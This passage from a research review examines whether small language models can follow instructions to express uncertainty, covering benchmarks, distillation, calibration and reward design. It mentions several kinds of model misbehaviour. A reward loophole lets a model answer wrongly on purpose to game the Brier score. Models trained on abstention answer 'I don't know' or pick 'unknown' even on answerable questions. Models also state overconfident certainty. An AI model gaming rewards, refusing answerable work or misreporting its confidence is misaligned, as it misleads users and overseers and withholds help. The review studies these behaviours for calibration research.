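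Scores also depend on test settings. Sun and colleagues switched off Qwen3.5 9B's thinking mode and measured a score of 37% on IFBench, while Liquid AI's *Deploy local agents everywhere with LFM2.5-2.6B* (2026) reports 56%. It is therefore safer to compare scores from the same set of tests than from different sets.

### A condition that the text does not show

An instruction to answer in under 50 words always applies, and a program can count the words. An instruction to answer in French if the question is in French applies only sometimes, but you can tell when from the question. Whether "If you are unsure, say so" applies depends on the model's own state, so it may apply to one model and not to another given the same prompt.

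A program can check whether a reply contains "I don't know", but not whether the model was unsure. Instructions to express uncertainty are therefore a poor fit for a test like IFEval, and for training that automatically rewards replies that pass such a check.

The instruction also conflicts with models' default behavior, since they usually answer with no sign of doubt. *Harness-IF* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, labels its 642 requirements by whether they are conditional and whether they conflict with what a model does by default. An uncertainty instruction has both properties, so a high IFEval score is weak evidence of how a model will respond to it.

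Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B share a pretrained model, but Tulu was better trained to follow ordinary instructions. In *STAIF*'s strict scoring, it met every requirement on 78% of IFEval prompts, against 65% for Llama. This training did not bring a larger response to the basic hedging instruction in *MetaFaith*, which raised both models' faithfulness scores by 0.05 and left Tulu's lower than Llama's.

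Small models have more trouble when a prompt contains many requirements, as system prompts often do. *LIFT* (2026) found that GPT-5.5's scores declined only mildly as requirements were added, while those of the weaker GPT-5 nano collapsed. Nano's scores fell more steeply with requirements that another model has to judge than with those a program can check. On Sun and colleagues' translation tasks, Qwen3.5 0.8B scored 41% with one requirement and 7% with several, while the 27B model scored 82% and 79%. Part of the small model's drop is arithmetic, since a model that meets each of three independent requirements 41% of the time would meet all three only 7% of the time. Still, an instruction to express uncertainty that would have worked alone may have no effect when a developer adds it to a long list of rules.

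Even among the strongest models, skill at one type of requirement does not guarantee skill at another. *ComplexIF* (2026) tested 14 models on multi-turn conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on requirements that a program can verify, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best on those about meaning.

### Conditional instructions by size

A model with 4 billion parameters can follow a conditional rule when the prompt shows whether the condition holds. Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, gave three models the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", followed by eight worked examples and a new number. Across six languages, Gemma 3 4B was right 93 to 96% of the time, while Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B were right 97 to 100% of the time.

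The researchers also studied how the models did this by copying activations from one prompt into another. When they copied a middle layer's activations from a prompt where the condition was false into one where it was true, the answer almost always switched. When they copied them from a prompt where the condition was still true but the two animals had changed places, the answer stayed the same. So the middle layers represented whether the condition was true, and later layers turned that into a word. A 4B model, the smallest in the study, can therefore test a condition and act on the result, at least when given eight examples.

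An instruction becomes harder to follow when its condition depends on the model's own answer. *KCIF* (Murthy, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could solve a multiple-choice question and then change the answer as instructed. One instruction was to add one to the correct answer if it was a number, and otherwise to print it unchanged. The table compares the score on this instruction with the score for giving the letter of the right option. The last column shows the relative drop averaged over all types of instruction, including reversing text and sorting lists.

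| Model | Give the letter | Add one if numeric | Average drop, all instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.36 | 0.02 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.44 | 0.02 | 70% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.55 | 0.44 | 57% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.81 | 0.56 | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.10 | 0.02 | 88% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.47 | 0.10 | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.28 | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.79 | 0.40 | 53% |

The Qwen scores for adding one seem to show a threshold between 3 and 7 billion parameters, while the Llama scores rise gradually. Smooth improvement could produce both patterns, because the model must get the question right and then change the answer correctly, and the scoring requires an exact match. But the relative drop also shrinks with size in both families, so small models lose more than their weaker knowledge would explain.

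Murthy and colleagues also included questions on which the instruction should change nothing, such as an instruction to add one to the answer when the answer is in words. Applying the instruction to these questions is the closest parallel to hedging an answer that the model has good reason to trust. Instructions to reverse text or change its case disrupted every model. With the other instructions, performance fell by 5 to 10% in Llama models, 20 to 30% in Phi and Qwen models, and 10 to 15% in the largest and leading commercial models. Misapplying an instruction therefore depended more on a model's family than on its size.

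### Telling a model to give the wrong answer

The strongest evidence that size is the limit comes from instructions that directly oppose a habit. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) told Qwen3.5 models to choose an incorrect option, report the opposite of a text's sentiment, or give twice the answer to a sum. The table shows how often each model failed to follow the instruction and gave the usual right answer, counting only items it had solved under a normal instruction.

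| Qwen3.5 size | Science questions | Reading questions | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 80% | 96% | 94% |
| 2B | 92% | 98% | 84% |
| 4B | 36% | 81% | 37% |
| 9B | 20% | 25% | 50% |
| 27B | 1% | 4% | 9% |

The 2B model meets every requirement on 67% of IFEval prompts, yet it almost never gives a wrong answer when asked to. Lack of knowledge cannot explain this, because the measure includes only items that the model had solved. The size at which the large drop occurs depends on the task. It comes between 2 and 4 billion parameters on science questions and between 4 and 9 billion on reading questions. Results varied most with the wording of the instruction at 4 and 9 billion parameters.

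For the multiple-choice and sentiment tasks, the researchers took the prediction from the first token's probabilities, with thinking mode off. A model therefore had to find the right answer and reject it before writing anything. An uncertainty instruction can make a similar demand, since "possibly" often comes before the answer. A small model might do better if it could write out its answer first. The experiment also covers only one model family and one post-training recipe. It shows that size matters for Qwen3.5, but with different training the change might occur at a smaller size.

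### Correct format, uninformative score

Asking models to state their confidence can separate the ability to follow a format from the ability to give an informative score. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* includes four models below 2 billion parameters. Only Llama 3.2 1B often broke the required format, though most of its replies still contained a usable score. The other three nearly always complied, but their scores were no more informative than Llama's.

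Training Llama to keep to the format would give a developer more scores, but nothing in these results suggests that the extra scores would help the developer find more errors. A study that measured only format would find one model below a threshold and three above it, although all four gave almost no information about their mistakes.

A model can also struggle to follow an instruction and still give some sign that a reply breaks it. *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* (Heo, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) asked four models to rate, from 0 to 9, how likely a reply was to have followed its instructions. On the models' own IFEval replies, AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.53. These scores are hard to compare because models make different mistakes and tend to confuse a well-written reply with one that follows instructions. Llama 2 7B rated well-written replies that broke the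 instruction 7.4 on average, and poorly written replies that followed it 7.0.

Heo and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 write replies of similar length and quality, and gave every model the same replies. Some followed the instruction, some clearly broke it, and some broke it subtly. The table gives AUROCs for separating replies that followed the instruction from those that clearly broke it. The middle column uses the probability that the model assigned to "follow instructions" over "not follow instructions".

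| Model | Stated confidence | Probability of "follow" | Probe on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.79 |

Mistral did best at stating confidence, and Phi-3-mini, the smallest model, did best on the probability measure. Heo and colleagues conclude that smaller models often outperform larger ones, and suggest that differences in tuning or architecture may partly explain why. But they compared only four older models from three families, and within Llama 2 the larger model scored higher on all three measures. For subtle violations, stated confidence fell to between 0.52 and 0.56 in every model.

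The instruction to use no punctuation had the lowest success rate in all four models, between 10 and 24%, but relatively high AUROCs. Heo and colleagues suggest that the models could detect the violation but not override a habit learned from their training text. The same may be true of some models that rarely hedge.

### What instruction tuning does to confidence

Training models to follow instructions can also make them overconfident. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separated the effect of instruction tuning from the effect of the chat format, the markers that show which text belongs to the user and which to the assistant. They gave exam questions to three base models of 4 or 8 billion parameters, three larger ones from the same families, and the instruction-tuned version of each, with and without the chat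 format. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) of the models' token probabilities.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | With chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

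Before instruction tuning, the small models were about as well calibrated as the large ones. Tuning caused most of the loss in calibration, and the chat format usually added a little to it. The smaller model in each pair lost more calibration than the larger one.

Accuracy probably explains most of that last difference. If all the calibration error is overconfidence, a model's average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. With the chat format, that sum is about 0.97 for both Qwen models, 0.99 to 1.00 for both Gemma models, 0.86 for the smaller Llama and 0.90 for the larger one. Tuning seems to have pushed the models in each family to a similar level of confidence, which produces a larger calibration error in models that get fewer answers right.

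When the researchers asked for a percentage instead, tuning and the chat format again made calibration worse in all six models, and the larger model's calibration worsened more in two of the three pairs. The models also stated higher confidence in an answer when the chat format marked it as their own than when it marked the same answer as the user's. The difference averaged 18 percentage points and did not shrink consistently with size. It was 20 points for Qwen3 4B and 35 for Qwen3 30B, but 8 for Llama 3.1 8B and 2 for the 70B version. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend a method that requires no training: presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for confidence. This lowers overconfidence, but they found no clear separation between the confidence scores of right and wrong answers.

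### How much to credit to size

Size cannot be the main reason models fail at format or other simple requirements, since a 1.2B model can do as well on these as much larger ones. Size also doesn't explain why stated confidence is so high, and instruction tuning raises it further in small and large models alike. Size does affect accuracy, and therefore how much harm a model does by always giving the same high confidence score.

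The strongest evidence for a size limit comes from instructions that make a model's output depend on its own answer. Small models fail at these even when they can solve the question and follow most ordinary instructions. An instruction to express uncertainty is at least as hard to follow, because the model must also judge whether its answer is right. But the sizes at which models improve differ between tasks and model families, and the evidence comes from models with their makers' standard post-training. A fairer test would give models of several sizes the same training in conditional instructions. If the small models still failed when the condition was visible in the prompt, size would be a likely cause. If they failed only when the condition was their own uncertainty, they would lack either an internal signal of uncertainty or a link between that signal and their output.

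## Does distillation pass the ability to small models?

Makers of small models often train them by distillation, in which the small model (the student) learns to copy the answers of a larger one (the teacher). The student also copies the teacher's expressions of doubt, which could help it respond well to an uncertainty instruction. But a model's stated confidence should reflect its own knowledge, and the student usually knows less than the teacher.

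### Three kinds of distillation

In the simplest kind of distillation, the teacher writes answers to a large set of prompts and the student learns to predict that text. If the teacher would answer a question with "1987" 70% of the time and "1989" 30% of the time, a single sampled answer doesn't show that split. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, distilled GPT-2 into the smaller DistilGPT2 this way on biomedical questions, and the students' answers varied less than the teacher's. In another experiment in the same paper, they varied about equally, so students may not always lose this variation. Training on several teacher answers per question brought the students closer to the correct answers and reduced invented content.

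A student can also learn to match the teacher's probabilities, so in the example it would receive both the 70% and the 30%. This requires access to those probabilities and works best when both models divide text into the same tokens. When Rath tried it between models that divided text differently, all nine students produced unusable output.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempt, and the teacher supplies its probabilities for the next token at each point along the way. The student therefore gets corrections on the mistakes it actually makes. Training minimises

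$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\bigr)\right]$$

where *x* is the prompt and *y*<sub><*t*</sub> is what the student has written so far. *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and is zero if they are identical.

### A teacher's confidence describes the teacher

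Suppose a teacher model writes "I'm sure it was 1920" about the Treaty of Tartu between Estonia and Soviet Russia, and the statement is true because the teacher knows the date. The student model doesn't know it. Training on this sentence might teach the student the date, but training on thousands of similar sentences also teaches it to begin answers about treaties with "I'm sure", including treaties whose dates it has never learned.

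In a hypothetical example, a teacher model answers 100 questions, says "I'm sure" on 80, and hedges on the other 20. The student model copies this wording exactly but gets far fewer answers right.

| | Sure and right | Sure and wrong | Hedged and right | Hedged and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 76 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Student | 30 | 50 | 1 | 19 |

When the teacher says "I'm sure", it is right 95% of the time, compared with 38% for the student. The student's hedges still carry some information, because questions that are hard for the teacher tend to be hard for the student too. But the AUROC for error detection falls from 0.88 for the teacher to 0.62 for the student, and the student says "I'm sure" on 50 of its 69 errors.

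The problem is smaller for questions that nobody can answer, since the student then only has to learn to recognise them.

### Learning from an overconfident teacher

A student trained on an overconfident teacher's probabilities can become overconfident too. Brown and Russell (2026), in *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, used Qwen2.5 7B as the teacher on algebra problems with five answer options. The student was a classifier with 86 million parameters that does not write text, so its confidence here is the probability it gives to its chosen option.

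One study compared ordinary distillation, in which the student learns from the teacher's output probabilities, with a version that uses a probe's probabilities instead. The probe was trained on the teacher's activations to predict the right answer.

| | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own output | 74.5% | 44.7% |
| Student of the teacher's output | 48% | 26.6% |
| Probe on the teacher's activations | 52% | 50.3% |
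| Student of the probe | 35.5% | 29.4% |

The probe reduced the student's overconfidence from about 21 points to 6. But it was not an ideal source of confidence scores for this student, because the probe was right half the time and the student less than a third. The comparison also covers only averages, which a student could match by giving every answer 29% confidence. The student's accuracy was close to the 20% expected from guessing, so few of its answers warranted high confidence.

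### When the teacher has seen the answer

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Certainty* that on-policy distillation does not avoid the mismatch, even though the student learns from its own attempts. They studied a form in which the teacher is the same model as the student but receives extra information, such as a worked demonstration, the correct solution or feedback on an attempt. Teacher and student therefore have the same knowledge in their parameters and differ only in their prompts.

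Let μ(*x*) be the student's chance of solving problem *x*, and μ<sub>T</sub>(*x*, *z*) the chance when the model also sees the extra information *z*. Developers choose *z* because it helps, so on average

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mu_T(x,z) - \mu(x)\bigr] > 0$$

Suppose the student solves a certain kind of problem 30% of the time, and the teacher, which is given the solution, solves it 95% of the time. A confidence score of 95% is reasonable for the teacher, but a student that learns to state the same score will be 65 points too confident. The student cannot determine when the teacher's certainty is justified, because that depends on information missing from the student's prompt. The same reasoning should apply to a larger teacher whose advantage is in its parameters, though Zhang and colleagues did not test one.

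They trained Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B on chemistry questions and on choosing the right software tool for a request. Their remedy changes only the confidence score, while the reasoning and the answer still come from ordinary distillation. The student attempts each training question eight times, and a program counts the correct answers. If three are correct, the researchers replace both the student's stated confidence and the score shown to the teacher with 0.375. The table shows the results for Qwen3 8B.

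| Training | Chemistry: accuracy | Chemistry: stated confidence | Tools: accuracy | Tools: stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 89.7% | 64.7% | 97.1% |
| Teacher sees demonstrations | 49.1% | 97.2% | 67.6% | 99.6% |
| Same, with measured success rates | 50.0% | 38.2% | 70.6% | 69.9% |
| Teacher sees feedback | 80.6% | 93.5% | 66.2% | 97.3% |
| Same, with measured success rates | 80.3% | 77.0% | 70.9% | 65.2% |

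When Zhang and colleagues tested ordinary distillation, stated confidence rose in all eight combinations of model, task and method, but accuracy rose more, so the gap between the two narrowed. In most cases it remained at 30 points or more. These figures support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that ordinary distillation makes overconfidence worse.

The remedy removed most of that gap and barely reduced accuracy. In one example, the user asked for the text of Proverbs 18:24, and both versions of the student added unnecessary settings to the request, which counted as an error. The ordinary student stated a confidence of 1.00, while the other stated 0.10.

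Eight attempts were enough, but with four or fewer the model stayed overconfident. A single attempt can only produce a target of 0 or 1. The method normally requires questions with known answers, but comparing the student's attempts instead with the answer the teacher gave after seeing the extra information worked nearly as well.

### Are the new scores informative?

A model's average confidence can fall without the low scores going to the wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a right answer gets a strictly higher score than a wrong one, which is AUROC without the half credit for ties. For Qwen on the tool task, this rate rose from 0.085 after ordinary distillation with demonstrations to 0.555 with the remedy. But random scores that never tied would get 0.5, so much of the rise could come from breaking ties.

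The Brier score gives a clearer test. A model with accuracy *a* that always stated *a* as its confidence would score *a*(1 − *a*), and it can score lower only if its confidence helps to predict which answers are right. None of the eight students from ordinary distillation scored below that figure. With the remedy, five of the eight did, including all four whose teacher saw feedback. Qwen on chemistry, for example, scored 0.134, compared with 0.158 for a constant confidence. These five students had learned to distinguish right answers from wrong ones to some extent, while the other three had mainly learned to state lower confidence.

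The new scores also did not transfer well between tasks. After learning from its success rates in chemistry, Qwen stated an average confidence of 95% on the tool task but was right 65% of the time, which is close to how the untrained model behaved. After learning from the tool task instead, it was much less confident on chemistry than after ordinary distillation, but it still gave a right answer a strictly higher score than a wrong one in only 35% of pairs, the same as without the remedy. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a general skill, but training on the tool task mostly just lowered Qwen's confidence on chemistry.

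### Results from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on six sizes of Qwen3. After ordinary distillation, stated confidence was close to 100% at every size. When they applied the remedy, confidence rose with accuracy, and calibration improved even in the 0.6-billion-parameter model.

The smallest model quickly learned to state its confidence in the required format, but the confidence it stated was far too low. Early in training, the 0.6B and 1.7B models used the format in only 50 to 80% of replies, but within 100 training steps they used it in more than 90%. The smallest model was right about 58% of the time, yet its average stated confidence was only about 30%. Zhang and colleagues treat this as an accurate signal of the model's limits, though it is about 28 points below its accuracy.

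The paper also presents overconfidence in leading models as a "scaling law of miscalibration". Of the 12 leading models tested on the chemistry questions, nine had an average stated confidence at least 15 points above their accuracy, but the other three (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6) were within 8 points. The makers of the nine models do not disclose enough about training to show whether distillation caused the overconfidence.

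### Confidence from the student's own repeated answers

*Uncertainty Distillation* (Hager, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) avoids the mismatch by leaving out the larger teacher. It distils the results of repeated sampling, which is informative but slow, into a short statement that the same model can make in one reply.

The model first answers each of 20,000 questions 100 times. The share of samples that give an answer is that answer's raw confidence, and a correction fitted to the known answers turns this share into a probability of being right. The researchers then sort the probabilities into five levels, from "very low" to "very high", and train the model to write its answer followed by the level. The table compares this with asking the model for its confidence before this training.

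| Model and test | AUROC when asked | AUROC after training | Accuracy when asked | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, exam questions | 0.548 | 0.743 | 61.3% | 53.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, social situations | 0.545 | 0.784 | 68.5% | 65.3% |
| Ministral 8B, exam questions | 0.587 | 0.693 | 63.7% | 60.1% |
| Ministral 8B, social situations | 0.539 | 0.632 | 72.1% | 71.2% |

Before training, the 3B model's answers to questions about social situations were right 68% of the time at its lowest confidence level and 65% at its highest, so instructing it to state its confidence gave no useful information. After training, the 3B model had a higher AUROC than the 8B model on both tests. The two models are not directly comparable, because the researchers trained only a small set of added weights in the larger one. But a 3B model can learn to give informative confidence scores,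 which is evidence against a capability threshold above that size.

The training lowered accuracy, especially for the 3B model on exam questions. This may be partly because the training data included wrong answers marked as low confidence, which can also teach a model to give wrong answers. In a model with under a billion parameters, adding up to three wrong answers per question raised AUROC from 0.723 to 0.757 but lowered accuracy from 53% to 45%. The method also needs questions that the model has not trained on. For a model that had already seen the questions, plain token probabilities detected errors slightly better than the trained statements did.

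A larger teacher can still be useful after this kind of training. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) checked models' reasoning steps against web search results and trained the models to mark each step as reliable or unreliable. They then used on-policy distillation from a stronger model that had learned the same task. For Qwen3 4B, a score combining the accuracy and helpfulness of long answers rose from 60.6 to 63.2 after the first stage and to 66.1 after distillation. The teacher judges claims the student has written, so its feedback addresses the student's errors more directly than the teacher's confidence in its own answers would. However, the score measures the quality of the final answers, not whether the student's reliability marks became more accurate.

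### Do refusals survive distillation?

Rath studied abstention in distilled models on 12,148 questions about social stereotypes. Each question describes two people without saying which one it applies to, and offers "unknown" as an option. "Unknown" is correct regardless of the model's knowledge, so a student model could safely copy that answer from its teacher.

Any further training can weaken a model's refusals, so Rath compared each distilled student with a control, the same model after ordinary fine-tuning on the same 51,760 prompts with human-written answers. Rath estimated the losses by chance by rerunning the untrained models with different random seeds. The last two columns show, in percentage points, how many more refusals became stereotyped answers after training, with a range where there were several training runs.

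| Student | Questions refused before training | Refusals lost by chance | Extra loss, fine-tuning | Extra loss, distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 77% | 0.3% | 3.0 to 6.4 | 5.8 to 8.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 83% | 0.4% | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 5% | 14.5% | −6.6 to −2.9 | −2.5 to 1.4 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 19% | 27% | 10.0 to 11.0 | 9.7 to 15.7 |

Gemma and Phi refused consistently before training. Both lost more refusals after distillation than after fine-tuning, but only by a few points. SmolLM2 rarely refused, and its distilled version kept about as many of its refusals as the untrained model did when run again.

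OLMo's refusals were too unstable to compare, and two runs of the same training recipe could produce very different refusal patterns. If a study had compared one run of this model before distillation with one run after it, changes that occur without any training would have looked like effects of distillation.

The losses have a simple likely cause. The teachers' answers contained almost no refusals, so the students had little to copy.

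### Option capture

The obvious fix is to add refusals to the training data. Rath did this with SmolLM2 1.7B, making 1 to 7% of the data examples whose correct answer was the letter of the "unknown" option. The resulting models chose "unknown" on nearly every ambiguous question, but also on nearly every question where the text made clear which person was meant.

Rath calls this habit option capture. To measure it, Rath added "Cannot be determined" to school science questions that all have a correct answer. The untrained model chose this option on 14% of the questions, the control on 3%, and a student distilled from Mistral 7B on 4%. The models trained with added refusals chose it on 63 to 95%. Most of them answered as accurately as the untrained model when the option was absent, so they had kept the knowledge but learned to choose the option when it appeared.

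Pairing each ambiguous question with a nearly identical answerable one did not teach the model when to refuse. Even when such pairs made up only 0.5% of the data, the model chose the added option to refuse on 39% of a harder set of science questions. It never chose that option on a common-sense test, apparently because the option had a letter there that the model had not seen in training. This suggests that the model learned a shortcut tied to the format of the question.

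Some small models often choose the added option even before any of this training. SmolLM2 with 360 million parameters chose it on 93% of the harder science questions, and the 135-million-parameter version chose it on 36%.

### Why Rath doubts what the option measures

Option capture can look like progress because a model that always answers "unknown" never gives a stereotyped answer. Most fairness scores therefore improve even as the model becomes useless on answerable questions.

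Rath also asked the questions without any options, and no distilled model refused more than 5.5% of the time. The questions on which a student had lost a multiple-choice refusal were no more likely than others to produce a stereotyped answer in this format, and they accounted for only 2 to 3% of all such answers. Rath concludes that the multiple-choice score measures how a model behaves when offered an abstention option, and is weak evidence of what it does when it writes freely.

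The doubt also applies to other tests that count how often a model picks "I don't know", but less to Second Guess, which relies mainly on changed answers.

### Longer tasks

Distillation also produces small models that work as agents, taking many steps and using tools. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing methods of measuring uncertainty were developed almost entirely for single questions and answers. A well-calibrated score at each step does not give a well-calibrated score for the whole task, because the chance of getting every step right also depends on how strongly errors at different steps are correlated.

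The student models in Zhang and colleagues' study learned to give one confidence score for a complete reply. The researchers left confidence at each step of a longer task to future work. Lin and colleagues tested four models as agents on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the number of steps taken. Averaging over whole tasks also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps.

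## Can direct training teach small models to express uncertainty?

A small model can also learn from its own right and wrong answers, without a larger teacher. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to state a probability with its answers to arithmetic questions. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) trained smaller models to say they were unsure on questions they had got wrong. If training gives a small model an ability that prompting did not bring out, its size alone was not what prevented it.

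### Training targets from the model's own mistakes

R-Tuning first has the model answer every question in a training set. The training text then gives the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model answered correctly and "I am unsure" if it didn't. Two models can therefore get different labels for the same question, which avoids the main problem with copying a teacher's confidence. In another version, the model answers each question ten times, and the half of the questions with the most varied answers get "I am unsure".

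Zhang and colleagues ranked each model's answers by confidence and calculated average precision, which is high when right answers come near the top. Averaged over four tests, R-Tuning scored 0.2 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning at 3 billion parameters, the same at 7 billion and 10 points higher at 13 billion. This looks like a capability threshold, but nearly half of the 10-point gap arose because ordinary fine-tuning gave worse results at 13 billion than at 7 billion. On the two sets of exam questions, the 3B model scored about 25%, which is what it would get by guessing among the four options and ranking its answers at random. It probably got too few questions right without guessing to learn from them.

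### A reward for accurate confidence

Many newer methods use reinforcement learning. The model answers and states a confidence, a program checks the answer, and the reward depends on both. The reward should be based on a proper scoring rule, under which a model does best on average by stating its true chance of being right. The Brier score is one. If a model is right with probability *q* and states *p*, its expected loss is

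$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

Suppose the model is right 30% of the time. If it states 0.9, the expected loss is 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.81 = 0.57. If it states 0.3, the expected loss is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, which is the minimum. If the loss were simply the gap between the stated confidence and the result (1 or 0), stating 0.3 would give an expected loss of 0.42 and stating 0 would give 0.30, so the model would learn to state 0 despite being right 30% of the time.

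A model trained on the Brier score alone could get a perfect score by answering wrongly on purpose and stating 0 confidence. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) closed this loophole with a reward of 2*p* − *p*² for a right answer and −*p*² for a wrong one, where *p* is the stated confidence. This equals one point for being right minus the Brier loss. If the model's chance of being right is *q*, its average reward is at most *q*², so it also gains by answering more questions correctly.

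On factual questions, this training reduced expected calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. A model that stated 35.8% confidence in every answer would have scored 0.230, so the new confidence scores helped somewhat to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write a marker in its reasoning when it was unsure. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong answer earned −2 without it and 0 with it. If *p* is the chance of being right, using the marker gives a higher expected score when 3.5*p* is more than 5*p* − 2(1 − *p*), which happens when *p* is below 57%. The reward therefore sets a confidence cut-off that isn't in the prompt. After training, 59% of wrong answers came with the marker, up from 38%. The method also worked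 on Qwen2.5 7B.

### Sensitivity in models from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, provide the best evidence on very small models. They asked each model a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knew the answer to that question. Their measure of sensitivity is

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{hit rate}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{false alarm rate})$$

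The hit rate is how often the model says "yes" to questions it gets right, and the false alarm rate is how often it says "yes" to those it gets wrong. Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a share into a position on a bell curve. A model with rates of 84% and 50% has a *d*′ of 1, and so does a more cautious one with rates of 50% and 16%. If the bell-curve assumption holds, a general tendency to say "yes" or "no" does not affect the score.

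Researchers trained a model by making many copies of it with small random changes to the parameters, scoring each copy, and moving the model towards the copies that scored best. A copy earned one point for a right answer and another if its "yes" or "no" matched whether the answer was right. When they rewarded only the match, a 1.5B model learned to answer "I don't know" to every question.

| Model | *d*′ before | *d*′ after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
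|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.20 | 0.93 | 43% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 1.02 | 36% | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.20 | 0.89 | 54% | 56% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.04 | 0.92 | 47% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 0.94 | 50% | 61% |

All five models ended up at about the level of GPT-5.2 (0.94) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.95), which had none of this training. The gain depended more on a model's starting level than on its size. Gemma started lowest and gained most, while Qwen2.5 7B started highest and gained least. These results are evidence against a capability threshold above 1.5 billion parameters for this skill.

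In the smallest model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, training seems to have strengthened the signal for detecting errors and tied the model's answers to it more closely. Before training, the probability of "yes" had an AUROC of 0.67 for error detection, which corresponds to a *d*′ of about 0.63 if the bell-curve assumption holds. The model's actual answers reached a *d*′ of only 0.20, so they left much of the information in the probabilities unused. After training, the AUROC was 0.75, equivalent to a *d*′ of about 0.96, and the answers reached 0.93. In the 7B model, the answers already used nearly all the information in the probabilities, and training mainly strengthened the signal.

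Park and colleagues also tested an uncertainty instruction that they had not used in training: "If you don't know the answer, just return 'I don't know'". The share of questions on which the model's choice to answer or abstain matched correctness rose from 52% to 65% at 1.5 billion parameters, from 60% to 78% at 3 billion and from 60% to 67% at 7 billion. Unlike *d*′, this share can change just because a model abstains more often. The trained 3B model got 41% of the questions right with this instruction and 51% without it, so it probably declined some questions that it could have answered.

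The training method affected how well the skill carried over to a new instruction. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, raised the 1.5B model's *d*′ to 0.70, but its score under the new instruction rose by only 3 points, compared with 12 for the evolutionary method. At 3 billion parameters, the score rose by 5 points with GRPO and 18 with the evolutionary method. Researchers who used only GRPO might have concluded that the 1.5B model was too small to apply what it had learned to a new instruction.

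To rule out answering "yes" to familiar names as a shortcut, the researchers taught the 1.5B model the answers to half of a set of questions about invented events. They then trained its self-assessment on ordinary trivia, and its *d*′ on the invented events rose from 0.20 to 0.65. Familiarity from pretraining cannot explain this, but the model may have recognised the questions it had just been taught.

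Older training methods did worse on the same measure, *d*′. R-Tuning greatly improved average precision, which it was designed to raise, but lowered the Qwen2.5 1.5B base model's *d*′ from 0.44 to −0.24. A calibration method cut the instruction-tuned 1.5B model's calibration error from 0.80 to 0.08 but raised its *d*′ only from 0.20 to 0.43.

### Training scores to match repeated answers

A model can also learn to express uncertainty without answers marked right or wrong, if it is trained to match its confidence to its own consistency. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a confidence score after each sentence and gets a higher reward when the score matches how often its repeated answers agree. It also predicts how well its scores will match. Among responses whose scores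 match better than average, training gives more weight to those with accurate predictions.

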